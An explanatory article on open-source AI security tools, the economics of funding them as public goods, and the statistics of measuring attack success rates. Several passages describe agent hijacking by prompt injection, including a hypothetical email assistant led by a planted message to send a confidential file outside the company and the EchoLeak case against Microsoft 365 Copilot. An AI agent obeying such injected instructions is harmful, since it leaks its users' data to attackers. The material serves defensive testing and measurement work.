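# Open-source tools, measurement and benchmarks for AI security as a public good

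## What do open-source ecosystems for AI security consist of?

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, and whatever they connect to, from people who try to misuse, mislead, steal or break them. Practitioners rarely build everything themselves. They use attack tools, testing software, file formats and models that others have published, and some send improvements back. An open-source ecosystem is a set of such projects and the people who write, use and fund them. Economists would call much of its output a public good, because one firm's use of a free test doesn't leave less of it for others.

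A company might build an assistant for staff email by downloading a language model, adding several libraries (packages of code that other people wrote) and giving the program permission to read the inbox, search company files and send replies. A program like this, which pursues a task by acting through other software, is an AI agent. An outsider could then send the company a message containing instructions for the assistant. Because the assistant receives its user's request and the outsider's message as one run of text, it may follow the outsider's instructions and email a confidential file outside the company.

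CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks in which someone puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, and the agent then takes harmful actions that its user never asked for. Hijacking is a form of prompt injection, in which text overrides the instructions a model is supposed to obey. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant, had this weakness. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how a single crafted email could make it leak company data to someone without an account or access. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025).

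Ordinary computer security only partly covers attacks on language models. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *garak* that these attacks consist mostly of language, so knowledge of cryptography and network protocols doesn't stop them. They add that what counts as a failure varies with the setting. An assistant that forwards a contract to an outside address may be doing its job or leaking a secret, depending on the company's policy.

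### Software for attack and defence

The company could test its assistant by writing hostile emails by hand. The program garak automates much of this work, known as red teaming, in which people are authorised to try to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. garak takes the address of a model or chat system and produces a full log of prompts and replies, a shorter "hit log" of the failures, and a summary report.

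In garak, each probe tests for one kind of weakness, and a run can send thousands of prompts. Optional components called buffs vary the prompts by paraphrasing them or changing how the text is encoded. Detectors then judge the replies, some by looking for keywords and others by using trained classifiers. Derczynski and colleagues concede that a keyword detector catches a single known problem and misses anything new.

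NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* sends each prompt ten times by default because a model's reply can differ each time. On its project page, a result of 840/840 means that the target produced 840 replies and the detector flagged none of them, which does not prove that the target is safe. The page also includes an old comparison in which ChatGPT was far more susceptible than an earlier GPT-3 model to hostile text disguised by encoding, presumably because it could decode more of it.

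PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, does a related job but leaves more of the planning to the tester. The tester supplies a target system and an attack strategy, and PyRIT produces a stored record of the exchanges. Microsoft (2024) released it for security professionals and machine-learning engineers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) lists automated testing over many turns of dialogue among PyRIT's strengths, which matters for an email assistant that remembers earlier correspondence.

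The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, comes from an older line of research. It takes in a machine-learning model and sample data, and gives out inputs that fool the model, measurements of its robustness, and defences to build in. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* names the four threats that ART addresses:

- Evasion changes a model's behaviour by modifying its input.
- Poisoning controls a model by modifying the data it learns from.
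- Extraction steals a model by sending it queries.
- Inference attacks the privacy of the training data.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) defines evasion using C(x), the label that a classifier gives to an input x. The attacker looks for a change ρ that is small by some chosen measure of distance and makes C(x + ρ) ≠ C(x). With images, the attacker can alter pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture but the classifier reports a different object. With the email assistant, the natural target is the filter that sorts incoming messages into safe and suspicious. The EchoLeak message got past such a filter, which Microsoft had installed to catch injected instructions.

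ART is better suited to testing the filter than the language-model assistant behind it. When Derczynski and colleagues wrote garak, red teams could already use ART on image systems. For language models, they depended on code that researchers had released with their papers, and much of it needed heavy modification before it would run on anything else.

### Benchmarks and the harnesses that run them

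A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A benchmark for the email assistant might contain a hundred mock inboxes, each with an ordinary user request, an instruction planted by an attacker, and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. CAISI has compared models in this way and found DeepSeek's more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models.

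Running a benchmark requires an evaluation harness, software that gives the test to a model, records what happens and computes the score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote a harness called *Inspect*. It takes a test and the name of a model, and returns a score and a log of every item. A test in Inspect has a dataset, usually a table of inputs and correct answers; one or more solvers, which give the input to the model and may let it use tools or work as an agent; and a scorer, which marks the result by comparing text, asking another model to grade it, or applying a custom rule. To test for hijacking, the company would put the mock inboxes in the dataset, use a solver to run the assistant in an isolated environment, and have the scorer check whether the confidential file went out.

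Evaluators need not start from nothing, as the package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) advertises more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Tools and prompt collections also overlap in practice. For example, the tool garak contains part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that can elicit abusive language from models, and leaves out the rest because a full run takes too long.

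"Harness" has a second meaning that often comes up alongside the first. In NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, a harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and limits what it may do. For the company with the email assistant, the agent harness is the code that gives the model access to the inbox and carries out its replies, while the evaluation harness checks whether the whole system can be trusted with mail.

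### Specifications and file formats

A specification is a published description of the form data must take, or of how programs must behave, so that software from different authors works together. The company relies on one as soon as it downloads a model, because the model arrives as a file. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's downloadable models, offers Safetensors, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a safe format for storing and sharing model weights. "Safe" here means that opening the file does not run hidden code, as could happen with a common older way of saving models in Python. A Safetensors file holds only arrays of numbers and their labels, though the model itself may still behave badly.

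Other specifications describe attacks or permissions. Agent Threat Rules, listed in Help Net Security's *20 open-source cybersecurity tools to keep your team ready for anything*, is an open format for rules that detect prompt injection, credential theft and similar attacks on agents. A defender who records a new hijacking pattern in a shared format can pass it to others without their having to buy the same product.

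Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about what a user or program may do, with open-source software to enforce them. A rule might let the assistant read the inbox but forbid it to send attachments outside the company. Such a rule limits the damage even if an attacker hijacks the assistant. This is an old idea in security called the principle of least privilege. The US government's request for information on agent security in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the controls that organisations have begun to apply to agents.

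### Open source, open weights and source available

The company's model is probably an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its weights (or parameters, the numbers produced by training), whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. Many people call such a model open source, though that term implies more than access to the weights.

Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition, has extended these four freedoms to AI. According to the summary by Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, people must be able to use an AI system for any purpose without permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. "Source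 available" is a looser label for code that anyone may read but whose licence withholds some of the other freedoms, such as commercial use.

| | Use | Study | Modify | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | For any purpose | Yes, with access to the components | Yes | Yes, changed or unchanged |
| Open weights alone | As the licence allows | Weights and behaviour; data and code may stay private | Possible by further training, within the licence | As the licence allows |
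| Source available | Often with limits, for example on commercial use | Yes, by reading the code | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence |

A model with open weights is not necessarily open source. Meta released the weights and architecture of Llama 2, but neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative recognises it as open source. DeepSeek published the weights and training methods of its R1 model, but not the training data. NVIDIA releases its open models under different licences, including Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and one it wrote itself, so a company using these models has to read the terms for each one.

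Even the Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't require the full training data, only "sufficiently detailed information" about it. Smith and colleagues report an unresolved dispute over this. One side argues that the data works like source code, because the weights encode patterns from it. The other argues that privacy, consent and copyright can make full release impossible. The first side has a strong point about security, at least on poisoning, because a company that can't see the data can test the finished model for planted behaviour but can't look for the cause.

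### How a project works

An open project keeps its files, and the history of every change to them, in a shared repository that anyone may read. Maintainers review proposed changes, accept or refuse them, and from time to time publish a release, which is a numbered version for other people to install. The UK AI Security Institute published ten releases of the Inspect package in September 2026 alone. Inspect requires about forty other packages, most of them general-purpose code with no connection to AI security, so the ecosystem includes much more than security tools.

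Suppose the company's engineers find that a garak detector misses a kind of leak they care about. They make a fork, which is their own copy of the repository, and fix the detector there. They can then offer the fix to the maintainers of the original project, known as the upstream project. If the maintainers accept it, every user gets it with the next release. If not, the company can keep using its fork, but its own staff must carry over each later improvement from upstream. Most forks never become rival projects, and developers routinely create one just to prepare a single change. The nearly 500 forks that IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox One Year Later with v1.4* reports, alongside a little over 40 contributors, therefore indicate interest in the toolbox more than division among its developers.

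Projects also move to new organisations. garak moved to NVIDIA's area of GitHub, the largest site for hosting repositories, and people with older copies had to update them to use the new address. In July 2020, IBM moved ART to a branch of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open projects for many companies. A foundation typically holds a project's name and provides rules for making decisions, so that the work can continue if one employer loses interest. ART has a public mailing list for discussing its technical governance.

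### From image classifiers to agents

The first widely used toolboxes served researchers who studied how small changes to an input mislead a classifier. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) cites two predecessors, CleverHans from 2016 and Foolbox from 2017. ART followed in 2018. By 2020 there were enough of these libraries for the survey *Machine Learning in Python* to compare them in a table, which includes Baidu's AdvBox.

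Chatbots introduced new targets for attack. garak dates from 2023, and Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), which uses the institute's earlier name, announced Inspect on 10 May 2024 and claimed it was the first such platform released by a state-backed body.

By summer 2026, much of the new work concerned agents. Microsoft's RAMPART turns a red team's findings, or a real incident, into tests that run again whenever the software changes. The email company could use it to check that last month's hijacking stays fixed. Agent Memory Guard checks what an agent writes to its memory and reads back from it, because an instruction stored there can steer the agent long after the original message is gone. Perplexity's Numbat records what agents do on staff computers and can block their actions. Many of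 these tools appear in an inventory that NVIDIA compiled in August for the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition it belongs to. The descriptions are largely promotional. They show that the tools exist and what their makers intend them to do, but it would take measurement to find out whether the tools would have stopped the email.

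## In what sense are these tools a public good?

In economics, a public good is both non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can practically stop other people from using it. Street lighting has both properties, while a sandwich has neither. Many things have only one. A film-streaming service is non-rival because it can add another viewer at almost no cost, but it excludes anyone who doesn't pay, so economists call it a club good. An open fishing ground is non-excludable but rival, because every catch leaves fewer fish for others.

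A public good doesn't have to be made or owned by a government. NVIDIA, a private company, adds to one each time it releases a new version of garak. A state laboratory with a waiting list doesn't provide a public good, even if taxpayers fund it, because its service is rival.

### Sorting the tools

| | Does one user leave less for others? | Can someone shut others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Released open-source code | No | No |
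| Open specification | No, and more users make it more useful | No |
| Maintainers' time | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted testing service | Yes, when the machines are busy | Yes |
| Open-weight model | Not the file, but the machines that run it | Partly, through licence terms and hardware costs |
| Published benchmark | Partly, because exposure wears it out | No |
| Benchmark with private items | To a lesser degree | Yes |

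Code is the clearest case. The company with the email assistant can download garak without making the next company's copy any worse. Anyone with a copy is also allowed to pass it on, so the developer can't withdraw a released version. Future versions are less certain. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that a company like Meta can stop releasing models or tighten the terms of its next licence at any time.

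Using open-source code doesn't deplete it, but its maintainers' time is limited. An afternoon that a maintainer spends on one user's bug report can't be spent helping the others. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (a different body from CAISI), urges software makers to contribute to the projects they use so that open source doesn't suffer a tragedy of the commons. Economists use that term for the ruin of a shared resource, such as a pasture, through overuse. Users of open-source software can exhaust the few people who maintain it, and they can all leave someone else to do or pay for new work.

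A hosted testing service fails both criteria for a public good, even if it runs open-source code. Suppose a firm offers to run garak on its own machines against any model a customer names. Each run occupies processors that another customer may be waiting for, and the firm can refuse anyone an account. Access to commercial models for testing fails the same criteria. According to Tan and colleagues, AI companies sometimes give outside evaluators credits worth $1,000 or more, but can monitor what they do and withdraw the access. The evaluators often can't confirm which version of the model they have tested.

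Open-weight models fall in between. Anyone can copy the weights as freely as any other file, but a large model is useless without expensive hardware and people who know how to run it. Tan and colleagues therefore call such models "impure public goods" and compare them to a free library so large that most readers would have to hire a guide to find a book. The comparison fits the largest models best, since smaller ones run on an ordinary computer. Open weights also help people produce other public goods. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that they lower the cost of independent security research, and researchers can then share the resulting filters, classifiers and monitoring software.

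Benchmarks are only partly a public good. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes a good benchmark as non-rival and non-excludable once it serves as a public standard. Yet in the paper's model, a test item becomes less able to tell systems apart as developers grow familiar with it. A buyer can read the scores without making them less useful to others, but a developer who trains on the questions makes the test worse for everyone else. The benchmark's owner can slow this by keeping the questions private, but that makes them excludable.

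### Why a private producer invests too little

In a competitive market, the price of a good tends towards the cost of making one more unit. Copying software costs almost nothing, so its price tends towards zero, as Ross Anderson explains in his textbook chapter *Economics*. This is good for users but bad for whoever paid for the first copy. Anderson says that, similarly, everyone can benefit from published science but the researcher captures only part of that benefit, so the world gets less research than would be ideal. He reports that economists estimate it gets about a quarter of the ideal amount.

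Esposito and Zhang apply this reasoning to benchmarks. They write B for a benchmark's validity, which in their model determines how precisely its scores reflect the real quality of the systems tested. Spending an amount I on expert authors, checking and renewal raises B. The benchmark is then worth V(B) to society and costs C(I) to produce. Society does best by choosing the I that maximises

V(B) − C(I).

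It should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of value. A private producer captures only a share α of the value, where α is between 0 and 1, and so maximises

αV(B) − C(I).

The producer of a tool or benchmark bears the full cost of each extra dollar spent on it, but much of the value can go to other people, so the producer stops spending sooner than would be best for society. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as shared measurement infrastructure that developers use to assess themselves, customers to choose products, funders to allocate money and regulators to decide when to step in. Few of these users pay the people who wrote the test.

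To see how large the shortfall can be, suppose that spending I on a benchmark produces 100√I of value, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An extra unit of spending then adds 50/√I of value. The best investment is where this equals the unit's cost of 1, which gives √I = 50 and I = 2,500. The benchmark is then worth 5,000, leaving society 2,500 better off.

If the producer receives a fifth of the value, or 20√I, an extra unit of investment brings in 10/√I, which falls to 1 when I = 100. The producer therefore stops investing at 100 and receives 200. Society gets a benchmark worth 1,000, for a net gain of 900 instead of the possible 2,500.

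The producer in this example captures 20% of the value but makes only 4% of the ideal investment, because the square root makes investment fall with the square of α. A producer that captured half the value would invest 625, a quarter of the ideal. These numbers are illustrative, and a different curve would change them. Nobody knows the real α for any AI benchmark, and Esposito and Zhang list its size as an open question.

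The underinvestment result also follows almost directly from the paper's assumptions that a producer captures only a share of a benchmark's value and gets no other reward. The paper's data measure the cost of expert labour, so they don't show whether those assumptions hold for real benchmark producers. They cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation tasks through the platform micro1. On average, these people earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This fits the claim that people who can write hard test items are scarce, but micro1 has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it recruits and supplies such people.

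Companies can spend heavily on private tests even when there is too little investment in shared ones. Esposito and Zhang observe that each company pays for its own red teaming and monitoring after release, and that little of what one company learns reaches the others. Ten firms with similar email assistants might each pay someone to write a hundred hostile test messages, with many duplicated across firms.

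### Putting a value on free software

Economists usually measure value by multiplying price by quantity. For open source, the price is generally zero, and nobody knows the quantity because people copy the software freely. Frank Nagle, an economist, describes this problem in *The Economic Value of Open Source* (2025), an interview with George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO). To get around it, *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper by Nagle, Manuel Hoffmann and Yanuo Zhou, estimates what it would cost to replace the software.

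*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) combines a census of the open-source code inside the products of tens of thousands of firms with scans of nearly nine million websites. For each widely used package, it counts the lines of code, estimates how many hours a programmer would need to write them, and multiplies the hours by wages. Rewriting all of these packages once would cost about $4.15 billion, which the paper calls the supply-side value. Under other assumptions, the figure ranges from $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion.

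The demand-side value is what firms would spend if each had to rewrite every package it used. A package that costs $100,000 to write and has 2,000 corporate users would add $100,000 to the supply-side total and $200 million to the demand-side total. This calculation gives $8.8 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The demand-side total is about 2,100 times the supply-side total. This ratio is a good measure of non-rivalry in practice, since it means the average dollar of programming in these packages serves roughly 2,100 firms.

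The headline estimate is a poor measure of what firms would lose if open source disappeared. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, accepts the supply-side estimate as far as it goes but objects that most firms wouldn't rewrite anything, because someone would rebuild each package and sell it to them. An appendix to the original working paper considers this possibility, and Whitacre finds a figure there of $177 million, about 50,000 times smaller than the headline estimate. He concludes that companies would spend almost nothing extra, which seems to go too far in the other direction. Taken at face value, $177 million is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the code, so sellers who collected only that much would never recover their investment. The true figure probably lies somewhere in the enormous range between the two.

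CISA cites the $8.8 trillion as the value that open source has created, but the method can't support that reading. The figure is a replacement cost, meaning the cost of doing the work again, and users might be willing to pay far more or far less than that for a package. The method also values code by its length, so a short program that prevents a serious leak counts for much less than a bloated one.

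The total may also be too low. The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3,000 developers are the digital foundation* notes that the study left out operating systems. On the other hand, the Linux Foundation, which exists to promote open source, sponsored the work, and Nagle is now its chief economist. These ties don't make the arithmetic wrong, but they are relevant when the largest number is the one that gets repeated.

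The estimate bears only indirectly on AI security. Its data describe software in use at the end of 2020, before garak, PyRIT or Inspect existed. Counting lines of code would also work poorly for benchmarks, because the hundred mock inboxes might need very little code. Most of the cost would go into devising attacks that work and checking that the scoring rule detects them.

A large total also doesn't prove underinvestment. Open-source software could be worth trillions and already have all the money it can use well. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the relevant quantity is the value of the next dollar spent, which replacement cost doesn't measure.

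### When the damage falls on someone else

An externality is a side effect of someone's decision that falls on other people and that the person deciding has no financial reason to consider. Pollution is the standard example. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review in *Science* by Anderson and Moore, compares pollution to insecure computers, whose owners don't bear the full consequences of connecting them to the internet. It cites the economist Hal Varian's observation in 2000 that a consumer might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but might not pay it to stop the same virus from using their machine to attack Microsoft's website.

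An AI agent with access to email creates the same problem. If someone hijacks a company's agent, it can send convincing messages from a genuine address to customers and suppliers, some of whom have AI agents of their own. When the company decides how much to spend on testing, it will consider its own losses but may ignore those of its customers and suppliers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues more generally that firms have less reason to invest in preventing harms that fall on third parties, especially when the harm is delayed or hard to trace.

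How much one organisation's carelessness affects others depends on how their efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes cases where reliability depends on the least effort anyone makes, the best single effort, or everyone's total effort. Anderson and Moore illustrate these with a medieval city. If each family guards a stretch of wall during a siege, the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it. If two champions settle the war in single combat, the outcome depends on the best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on everyone's combined effort.

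Software involves more than one of these. Writing it is often like guarding the wall, since one careless programmer can let the attacker in. If each of the roughly 40 packages that Inspect requires had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, the chance of at least one such flaw would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The 1% is invented, but each added package increases the risk. Anyone who installs Inspect shares that risk, however careful they are.

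The success of a search for flaws depends more on total effort, because each additional tester makes the system a bit safer. In Varian's model, when only total effort counts and people decide independently, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work and everyone else free rides. An open scanner that one large company maintains and thousands of others download looks similar.

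*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses the problem between a model's developer and its business customers. In this theoretical model, the developer first decides how much to spend on additional safety training, which helps every customer, and then bargains with each customer over the fee. Each customer then decides how much to spend on training its own version, which helps nobody else. The developer may spend too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. The customers, who compete with one another, generally spend more than would maximise the industry's profits. The paper is about toxic output and bad advice rather than deliberate attacks, but its equation for the cost of accidents has the same form as one that economists had already proposed for security breaches. If the result carries over to security, protection that belongs in the shared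 model will tend to be added separately to the products built on it.

Buyers usually can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they can do little to push developers to improve security. Anderson and Moore compare the software market to the used car market. Suppose a town has 50 good cars for sale, each worth $2,000, and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers won't pay $2,000 for a car that may be bad. At $1,500, the average value, the owners of good cars won't sell, so the price falls towards $1,000 and only bad cars remain. In the same way, a developer who spends heavily on making an email assistant hard to hijack can't charge more for it if customers have to take its security on trust.

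A credible public test would help with this by letting customers reward the better assistant, even if they never ran the test or heard of the people who wrote it. Making the test free also encourages companies to run it, which partly protects other people. Such a benefit to others is a standard argument for a subsidy.

### What firms supply for their own reasons

There are plenty of free tools, even though this theory might lead one to expect very few. Firms have good commercial reasons to provide them. Anderson's chapter *Economics* describes how companies that can't charge for information give it away and earn money from advertising or in a parallel market. NVIDIA sells the chips that people run models on, so it gains when customers feel safe running more models. Microsoft needs tools like PyRIT for its own products, which include cloud services and an office assistant. Releasing such a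 tool costs little more than keeping it private, and outsiders may improve it.

Organisations can also benefit from contributing to other people's projects. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey with 567 responses, in which 72% of organisations said they contributed and the average estimate of the benefits was 2.5 times the costs. Part of the saving comes from having fewer private forks to keep up to date. The average respondent maintained 86 forks at about 60 hours each per release, or more than 5,000 hours in total. These are the respondents' own estimates, in a survey by an organisation that encourages contribution, and firms that expect no return presumably don't contribute. Still, it is believable that the benefits exceed the costs, because a company that fixes a garak detector and doesn't send the fix upstream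 has to maintain it in a private fork.

This is a strong objection to any claim that the market won't supply open security tools at all. A firm that sells a related product has an additional reward that α in Esposito and Zhang's model leaves out. But the firm gets that reward only for particular kinds of work.

Security tools spread more easily when they are useful to the first firm that adopts them. Anderson and Moore describe how SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer securely, spread one firm at a time because each firm benefited straight away. More secure versions of the internet's addressing and routing systems needed many organisations to adopt them together, and in 2006 they were still struggling to spread. A scanner like garak resembles SSH because a firm can benefit from using it alone. A common format for describing attacks on agents is closer to the routing system,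 since it is of little use until other defenders also adopt it.

Companies also have little commercial reason to fund tests whose results might hurt their sales. Esposito and Zhang argue that firms have an incentive to steer benchmarks towards what their own systems do well, so the market can produce too many flattering tests and too few independent ones. For example, a company that sells email assistants has much more reason to publish a test that its product passes than to pay for a difficult hijacking benchmark on which its product might come last.

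Upkeep is also hard to finance this way. Checking old dependencies or replacing test items that are no longer useful attracts hardly any attention compared with releasing a new tool. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that red teaming and monitoring of open models need steady investment, which volunteers and poorly funded organisations can't reliably provide.

Some users aren't important customers for any company. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) traces the lack of regional benchmarks to public institutions as well as industry, and proposes a shared platform with a Latin American leaderboard. The paper covers AI evaluation in general, but it is easy to imagine the same gap in security. A hospital whose patients write in Quechua would want to know whether its AI assistant resists hostile messages in that language, but a chip maker or cloud company would gain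 very few sales by finding out.

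## How is the security of an AI system measured?

Suppose somebody does pay for a good hijacking benchmark, and the company with the email assistant runs it. The assistant sends the confidential file outside the company in 20 of 200 attempts, so the attack success rate is 10%. Whether 10% is good depends on which attacks the test used, how far the figure might be off by chance, and whether another laboratory would get the same result.

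These are ordinary questions in metrology, the science of measurement. A metrologist decides which property to measure, checks that the instrument measures that property and not something else (validity), estimates how large the error could be (uncertainty), and finds out whether others get the same result when they repeat the measurement (reproducibility). In the CAISI research post *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many AI evaluations don't specify precisely what was measured, much less whether the measurement was valid. They give the example of claims about a model's "mathematical reasoning" based only on its accuracy on a set of maths problems.

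Construct validity is how well a test measures the property that people say it measures. For example, a hijacking benchmark whose hostile emails are all in English may have good construct validity for an English law firm but very little for a hospital whose patients write in Quechua.

### Standards, traceability and calibration

A shop can trust its scales because someone has calibrated them by putting a known weight on them and recording the error. A laboratory has compared that weight with a more accurate one, and so on up a chain that ends at a national standard. Metrologists call this traceability, and every link in the chain has a stated uncertainty. In the UK, the chain ends at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), founded in 1900. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* says that the physical infrastructure has existed for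 over a century but that a digital equivalent has not.

A company can't calibrate an AI security test the way it would check a scale against a known weight, because laboratories haven't agreed on a reference, such as an assistant that gives in to exactly 10% of a standard set of attacks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends a rough substitute. Before the full test, evaluators should run a few items, check that the results broadly match the developer's published scores, and investigate any large difference. This can reveal, for example, that a hosting provider is running a degraded version of the model. But the developer's own test is also uncalibrated, and the developer wants a good score.

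Open-weight models would make better reference objects than commercial services, because two laboratories with the same file know they are testing the same model. Shared test data would also help. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, announced an evaluation programme with common data, metrics and scoring. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can't see the datasets, which keeps the questions out of their training data. A security standard would also need a fixed set of attacks.

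An attack success rate depends on the attacker's skill, knowledge and patience, so it means little without a description of the attacker.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares a red-teaming result to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors care about the patients in the trial mainly because those patients stand in for future ones. Similarly, the 20 successes in 200 attempts estimate α, the probability that an attack of this kind succeeds.

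That probability has a definite value only once the tester chooses a threat model, which consists of a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of attackers' possible goals, and the conditions they work under. For the email assistant, success might mean that a confidential file reaches an outside address. The goals might cover the various things thieves want from an inbox, and the conditions might allow one email per attack, from someone who can't see how the assistant responds. Changing any of these choices would change α, even if the assistant stayed the same.

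Chance is the easiest source of error to calculate. If the 200 attempts are independent, the standard error of a success rate p is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/200) ≈ 0.021.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 6% to 14%. Another assistant that scored 13% in a test of the same size might be no worse.

A perfect score is uncertain too. When no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the same level of confidence. That limit is 1.5% for 200 attempts and about 0.4% for the garak result of 840/840. But if the 840 replies came from 84 prompts sent ten times each, and repeating a prompt gave no new information, the limit would be nearer 4%.

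Repeating the same scenarios can also make the company's result look more precise than it is. Suppose its 200 attempts were really 20 scenarios with ten attempts each, and the assistant disclosed the file every time in two scenarios and never in the other 18. The rate is still 10%, but the company has tested only 20 different situations. With Wilson's method, which suits small samples, the interval widens to about 3% to 30%.

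The scoring adds errors that a larger sample won't remove. A program can easily check whether a file left the company, but it is harder to tell whether a reply hinted at the contents of a confidential contract, and evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is then

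TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If α is 10% and the judge correctly labels 90% of real successes but also labels 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be 0.09 + 0.045, or 13.5%. A third of the reported successes would be false positives, even though the judge looks quite accurate.

Judge errors distort comparisons more when the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks succeed 50% of the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured success rate is 60% for one system, where most of the judge's errors are false alarms, and 46% for the other, where most are missed successes. In practice, automated judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

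The test items can also be wrong. Chu and colleagues published 160 "harmful" prompts that were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found only one where a helpful answer would clearly break it. A model can therefore score badly on such prompts for giving helpful answers that may not break the policy.

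### This benchmark, or others like it?

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises the February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

In the example with 20 scenarios, the company would almost certainly get 10% again if it reran the same scenarios, so its benchmark result is nearly exact. For new scenarios of the same type, the interval is about 3% to 30%. The simple interval of 6% to 14% is therefore too wide for the original scenarios and too narrow for new ones. The company should care about the result for new scenarios, since attackers won't restrict themselves to the 20 it tested.

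AI 800-3 recommends a technique called a generalised linear mixed model, which other fields already use. In a simple version, the probability p that model m answers question i correctly follows

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of m − difficulty of i.

In a mixed model, the analyst treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a common distribution and estimates everything together, so each language model's answers help to show how hard the questions are for the others. NIST applied this approach to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than the simpler methods, but it required more assumptions about the data. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark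 accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a leaderboard could rank one above the other without good evidence that it would do better on new questions.

The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, the models tended to get a given question either consistently right or wrong, while on the argument task they were more likely to change their answers between attempts.

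None of the three benchmarks tests security. Generalised accuracy assumes that the questions are a fair sample of a larger population, which fits security poorly because an attacker looks for the emails that work. The mixed model can give a reliable interval for attacks like those in the test, but no statistical method can extend that interval to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### When the attacker can try again

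An attacker who fails to hijack an email assistant can usually send another email. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%.

Using the average from a benchmark in this formula gives the right result only if every scenario is equally difficult. The table shows three assistants that all have an average success rate of 10% on the first attempt.

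| How the 10% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario succeeds 10% of the time | 10% | 65% | 93% |
| Half succeed 20% of the time, half never | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| One in ten always succeeds, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

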